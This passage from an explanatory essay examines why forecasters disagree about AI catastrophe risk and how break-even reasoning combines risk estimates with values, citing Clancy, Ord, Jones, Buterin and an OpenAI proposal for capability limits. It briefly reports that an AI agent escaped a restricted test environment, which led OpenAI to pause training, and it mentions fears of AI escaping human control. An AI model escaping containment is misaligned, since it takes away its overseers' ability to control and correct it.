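An experiment could test this better by giving a random half of participants an accurate account of how past technologies turned out, including the failures, and then asking everyone to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. If the account changed people's views of technology but not their estimates for AI, those estimates probably did not depend much on the historical record.

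### Why factual beliefs can be hard to change

Some people do change their estimates easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average estimate of the risk among 89 people polled before and after a public event about AI risk at Harvard rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. They had chosen to attend and were only moderately confident in their first answers, and nobody knows whether the change lasted.

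The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration had firmer views. An entirely factual outlook can be very hard to revise, so their failure to converge does not by itself show that values were behind the disagreement. The sceptics' final median of 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, and the concerned group's 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 208 times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it is not, and few observations are that strong.

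Shared evidence can even widen the gap, as it did for the two people who had counted different numbers of past inventions. Alarming evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the sceptics' estimate to 1.2% and the concerned group's to 71%. Equally strong reassuring evidence would bring the two estimates within about 2.4 points of each other.

The sceptical and concerned forecasters would probably disagree about how strong the evidence is, because they trust different people. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. The concerned forecasters would learn a lot if AI alignment researchers changed their minds, but the median sceptic would learn nothing from that. This is still a disagreement about evidence, since it concerns whose judgment is reliable, but neither group can settle it by citing the experts it trusts.

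Beliefs about the pace of change are especially hard to shift because they summarise many years of experience across many subjects. Someone who has watched dozens of revolutionary products arrive late should not stop believing that change is usually slow just because one field has moved quickly. But they should start treating that field as a possible exception, and there are signs that superforecasters have done so.

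The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how important a technology a panel expected AI to be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. In the nine months between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their average rating from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap between the groups by about half. The scale measures the size of AI's effects, not whether they are good. When asked about the next 20 years in the United States, 70% of superforecasters still expected AI's overall effect to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

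## How do estimates and values combine in decisions to go ahead?

Suppose two ministers both think a powerful AI system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but one votes to allow it and the other votes against. Neither may have made a mistake, because the decision also depends on how good they think success would be and how bad they think failure would be. A patient with a fatal illness might sensibly accept an operation that has a 40% chance of killing them, but few people would accept a 1% chance of death to have a wart removed.

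### The break-even probability

Let *B* be the benefit if all goes well and *L* the loss if it does not, both compared with not going ahead. If *p* is the probability of disaster, the average result of going ahead is:

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

This is positive when *pL* is less than (1 − *p*)*B*. Adding *pB* to both sides shows that *p*(*B* + *L*) must be less than *B*, so it is worth going ahead if:

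*p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

The minister who voted yes might think the loss would be nine times as large as the benefit, which puts the threshold at 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. The minister who voted no might think it would be 99 times as large, which puts the threshold at 1%. The threshold also explains how a sceptical forecaster could call a 1% risk high.

Deciding how many times worse extinction is than going without AI's benefits requires judgments that evidence about AI cannot settle, such as whether to count people who have not been born. Evaluating past technologies requires similar judgments.

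The formula compares going ahead with doing nothing, but people can often wait. Suppose a company estimates a 5% risk and thinks the loss would be nine times the benefit. Going ahead is worth 0.5*B* on average. If five more years of safety research would halve the risk, going ahead then would be worth 0.75*B*. The company should wait unless the delay would do more than 0.25*B* of harm, for instance because patients die before AI finds a treatment. Waiting can be the best choice even though 5% is well below the 10% threshold.

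Competition can change the answer. If a rival would launch a system with a 10% risk as soon as this company stopped, stopping would be worth nothing on average, and launching the safer system would be better. Every company in a race can use this excuse, but it fails if they can all agree to wait.

The formula also treats a gamble with everyone's lives like any other bet. Some people would reject such a gamble at any odds, because most of those who would die never agreed to it.

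### Faster science and engineered pandemics

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to biology. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also let small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner. Clancy calls the period after this becomes possible the "time of perils" and assumes it will begin around 2038. The model compares a world where science continues with one where it stops for a year, delaying both the benefits and the danger.

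In the model, a year of science permanently raises everyone's income by 0.25% and produces 56% of a normal year's gain in life expectancy. Discoveries take about 20 years to become technologies and another 54 to reach the average person, so these benefits arrive after 74 years, whereas a virus can spread around the world in weeks. Clancy values a year of healthy life as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1% for a year. The model also includes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help predict the future, which reduces the weight of distant benefits.

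For the danger, Clancy used forecasts from the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, after superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts had debated each other.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of dying each year in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Chance of extinction each year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Good done by a dollar of science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |

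The last row measures value relative to a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. By that measure, science is an excellent investment on either forecast if extinction is impossible. Its benefits and harms would balance only if engineered pandemics killed an extra 0.13% of people every year, roughly the share that covid-19 killed worldwide in 2021. The two groups' forecasts of the death rate differ by a factor of 18, but both are far below that level.

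Extinction makes the decision much harder, because the loss then includes the whole future. Clancy measures the value of that future in years of today's global welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, faster science is a mistake if the future is worth more than about 19,000 such years; on the experts' figures, the limit is about 95. A simpler version of the model, with larger health benefits, raises these limits to about 91,000 and 470.

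The value of the future depends heavily on how much one discounts it. American government guidance on cost-benefit analysis recommends a rate of 1.1% a year for the longest-run effects. At that rate, under Clancy's formula, a future much like the present but with incomes growing by 1% a year is worth about 130 years. Without discounting, a one-in-a-trillion chance of humanity settling the galaxy, with a billion times as many people for billions of years, would alone be worth at least a million years.

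| Value of the future, in years of today's welfare | On superforecasters' figures | On experts' figures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Speed up science | Speed up science |
| 130 | Speed up science | Pause |
| 1 million | Pause | Pause |

Whose forecast is right matters only in the middle row. Two people in the other rows could agree about every fact and still make opposite decisions.

Clancy gives the superforecasters a 75% chance of being closer to the truth than the experts. If the experts are right, there is a 50% chance that scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, so slowing down would not help. There is also a 50% chance that faster science would reduce the risk by producing defences sooner. Multiplying 25% by 50% and again by 50% gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

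Clancy admits that this does not settle the matter, since the losses in those 6% of cases could exceed the gains in the other 94%. The break-even formula makes the gamble acceptable if the average loss is less than 15 times the average gain. But Clancy declines to do the full calculation, distrusting models so far from historical experience, and recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals. That is sensible if other policies can reduce the risk, but if they cannot, setting the calculation aside amounts to deciding in favour of speed.

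The model does not cover AI. Clancy left it out partly because companies drive progress in AI, while academic laboratories still make most of the basic discoveries in biology.

### When progress hastens the end

The philosopher Toby Ord found a gap in the usual case for progress. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he asks what would happen if people could move every kind of progress forward by a year. His answer depends on whether humanity's end would also come a year sooner. Imagine a civilisation with five years left, in which the quality of life rises by one point a year:

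| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| A year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 14 |

Faster progress doesn't change the end date if something like an asteroid is the cause, but it brings the date forward if people destroy themselves with an invention, because they reach that invention earlier. In the second case, they skip a year at today's quality of life and get nothing in exchange, so the total always falls.

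Historians can show that progress has made lives better, but they cannot tell from their figures which kind of end to expect for humanity. Ord therefore thinks this evidence could be "entirely moot" for deciding whether to go faster. It would still support choosing progress over stagnation, which is a different choice from whether to speed progress up.

The argument against speed is weaker than it first appears. In the example, speeding up gains five points if the end date is fixed and loses one point if it moves. By the break-even formula, speeding up is worthwhile unless the chance that the end date moves is above 5 in 6. The loss is small because Ord assumes that the same end comes whatever people do, only sooner. If haste caused an otherwise avoidable catastrophe, people would lose the whole remaining future. Ord does not claim that faster progress is bad, and he lists the amount at stake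 in each case among the things that researchers should model.

An answer in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a thread on an online forum for the progress movement, recommends an argument by the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He reasons that because rich societies spend more on safety, faster growth might shorten a dangerous period for humanity, though each year of it would be riskier. This could reverse Ord's result, provided the extra money goes into safety early enough.

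### How much risk is wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones considers whether to run a hypothetical AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a fixed chance of causing extinction each year it runs. Americans' choices about safety suggest that they value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average person's annual consumption.

If the annual risk is 1%, the expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should run the AI. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and they should switch it off immediately. Jones made up both risks for illustration, but they show how a small factual disagreement can reverse a decision.

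Even at 1%, people should not run the AI for ever. As they get richer, they have more to lose and less need of further riches. The key assumption is how quickly extra money loses its value:

- If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, people should run the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times as rich and accept a 1-in-3 chance of extinction.
- If there is a limit to how good money can make life, they should stop much earlier. In a standard version of this assumption, a life worth six points today would be worth only seven with infinite wealth. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

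Both groups face the same danger each year and differ only in how much they value being rich. In the second case, wealth can add at most one point and extinction would take away six, so even infinite wealth would not justify a single gamble with more than a 1-in-7 chance of extinction. Someone who is poor today has more to gain and could reasonably accept a larger risk than someone who is rich.

Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks from AI if it greatly reduces deaths from other causes than if it only makes them richer, because extra years of life do not lose their value as quickly as extra money. Andreessen's point about preventable deaths is therefore serious, but it does not by itself show that the benefits outweigh the risk.

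Waiting can also be worthwhile in models like this. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that people should sometimes delay a new technology if its harms are hard to reverse. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to Jones's model. The version corrected for a coding error in August 2025 reports that a pause is the best choice for some input values.

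### Enthusiasts who see danger

People can love technology without thinking it safe, though the two often go together. In June 2021 Jason Crawford posted *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* on a forum for effective altruists, asking why people who worry about existential risk ("XR") disagreed with the progress movement. Crawford compared humanity to a car on a highway. Both sides agree that the trip is good and that going faster would be better as long as nobody crashes. The people worried about existential risk think the driver needs a better grip on the wheel before accelerating, and perhaps should slow down. People in progress studies think the car is already slowing and want to speed it up again.

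If this is right, the two sides share a goal and disagree about how well people can control the technology. But they might also disagree about how much worse a catastrophe is than a delay, which is a question about values. In the wider discussion, Crawford resisted a general fear of progress on the grounds that progress was too obviously valuable and people were too bad at predicting and controlling future risks. Neither is a reason to think the risks are low. Poor control would normally be a reason for more caution, though it may also mean that slowing down would achieve little.

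In "My techno-optimism", a November 2023 essay published a month after Andreessen's manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, distinguished more sharply between enthusiasm for technology and the belief that it is safe. Buterin thinks technology has done enormous good and that delaying it is very harmful. He also thinks AI is fundamentally different from other inventions and could cause human extinction. He proposes speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Nielsen holds a similar mixture of views.

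Buterin's approach requires people to judge in advance which inventions will help defenders, and they will sometimes be wrong. Von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate useful from harmful research for more than about a decade. Clancy replies that even a few years could be valuable if AI is about to transform the world. That seems right for a vaccine that people need before a pandemic begins, but a few years may not be enough against a lasting danger.

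Company leaders can also combine the two attitudes. In November 2026, Sam Altman, who once tweeted that techno-optimism was the only good solution, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on AI's abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but argues that superintelligence should not get too far ahead of people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that did not comply.

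Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than let it take away humanity's control over its future. This ranks two outcomes, but a company has to decide without knowing which outcome will follow. Two people could agree with the ranking, yet one might accept a 10% chance of losing control while the other refuses a 0.1% chance. To turn the commitment into a rule, OpenAI would need to state how much risk it would accept.

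The proposal addresses the disadvantages of delay. OpenAI reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that the pause put it at a disadvantage against competitors. Shared limits would reduce that disadvantage. They would also restrain OpenAI's rivals, which gives the company a commercial reason to want them, but the proposal could still be a good idea.

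Twelve days earlier, an even more varied group had agreed on *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

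The signatories include Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%; Nate Soares, the president of MIRI; Steven Pinker, whose work supplied the main example of optimism about the past; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything".

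The signatories could agree on the statement because it gives no probability of catastrophe. A person who expects extinction might sign it to slow the race. An accelerationist might sign because they fear that one company will gain too much power, or because they think the company exaggerates the danger to win favourable regulation. The list of names shows that people with very different attitudes to technology can support the same public criticism of an AI company, but it does not show that accelerationists have come to share Yampolskiy's fears.

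### Letting wishes change the estimate

In the break-even formula, evidence about the danger belongs in *p*, and judgments about what matters belong in *B* and *L*. An optimist who lowers *p* because they want the benefits is treating a preference as evidence. Suppose an investor honestly estimates a 5% risk, but their values set the threshold at 1%. They might then look for flaws only in the alarming studies until their estimate falls to 0.5%. It would be better to admit that the system is too dangerous, or to argue openly that its benefits are larger than they seemed.

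A critic makes the opposite mistake by raising *p* because extinction would be so terrible. Suppose the critic's honest estimate of the risk is 2%, and the critic thinks the loss would be 19 times the benefit, which sets the threshold at 5%. Raising the estimate to 10% for safety counts the badness of extinction twice, because the threshold already includes it. If 2% still feels too dangerous, the critic probably thinks the loss is more than 49 times the benefit, and should argue for that. Either mistake misleads people with different values, who need an honest estimate to make their own decision.

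Clancy found a sign of such bias among pessimists in the 2022 tournament. Participants estimated the chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption, would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The third of participants who worried most about AI gave 0.14%, while the third who worried least gave 0.01%. AI does not cause these disasters, so the difference probably reflects a gloomy temperament or a habit of giving high numbers to rare events.

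Clancy thinks the pessimists are more likely to be biased, because gloomy people may choose to study catastrophes, whereas superforecasters who are too hopeful learn from their mistakes. Clancy also cites biosecurity experts whose forecasts implied about 2.75 biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022, but apparently only one occurred. Even if 2.75 had been the right average, though, chance would have produced one attack or none about a quarter of the time. Selection can also favour optimists, since people excited about AI are more likely to build it.

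People on either side can check whether AI's benefits are influencing their estimates of its danger by imagining that those benefits have changed. Suppose an optimist learns that ordinary research will soon produce a cancer treatment they had expected from AI. This makes AI less valuable but doesn't change how likely it is to kill everyone. If the optimist's estimate of the danger rises, the hope of a cure had been holding it down. Likewise, a critic should not lower their estimate just because AI turns out to have an extra use.

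News about AI's abilities can justify changing estimates of both its benefits and its danger. Jones points out that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten humanity. Someone who expects enormous benefits because AI will be very capable therefore has a reason to raise their estimate of the risk, unless they have evidence that people can control such AI.
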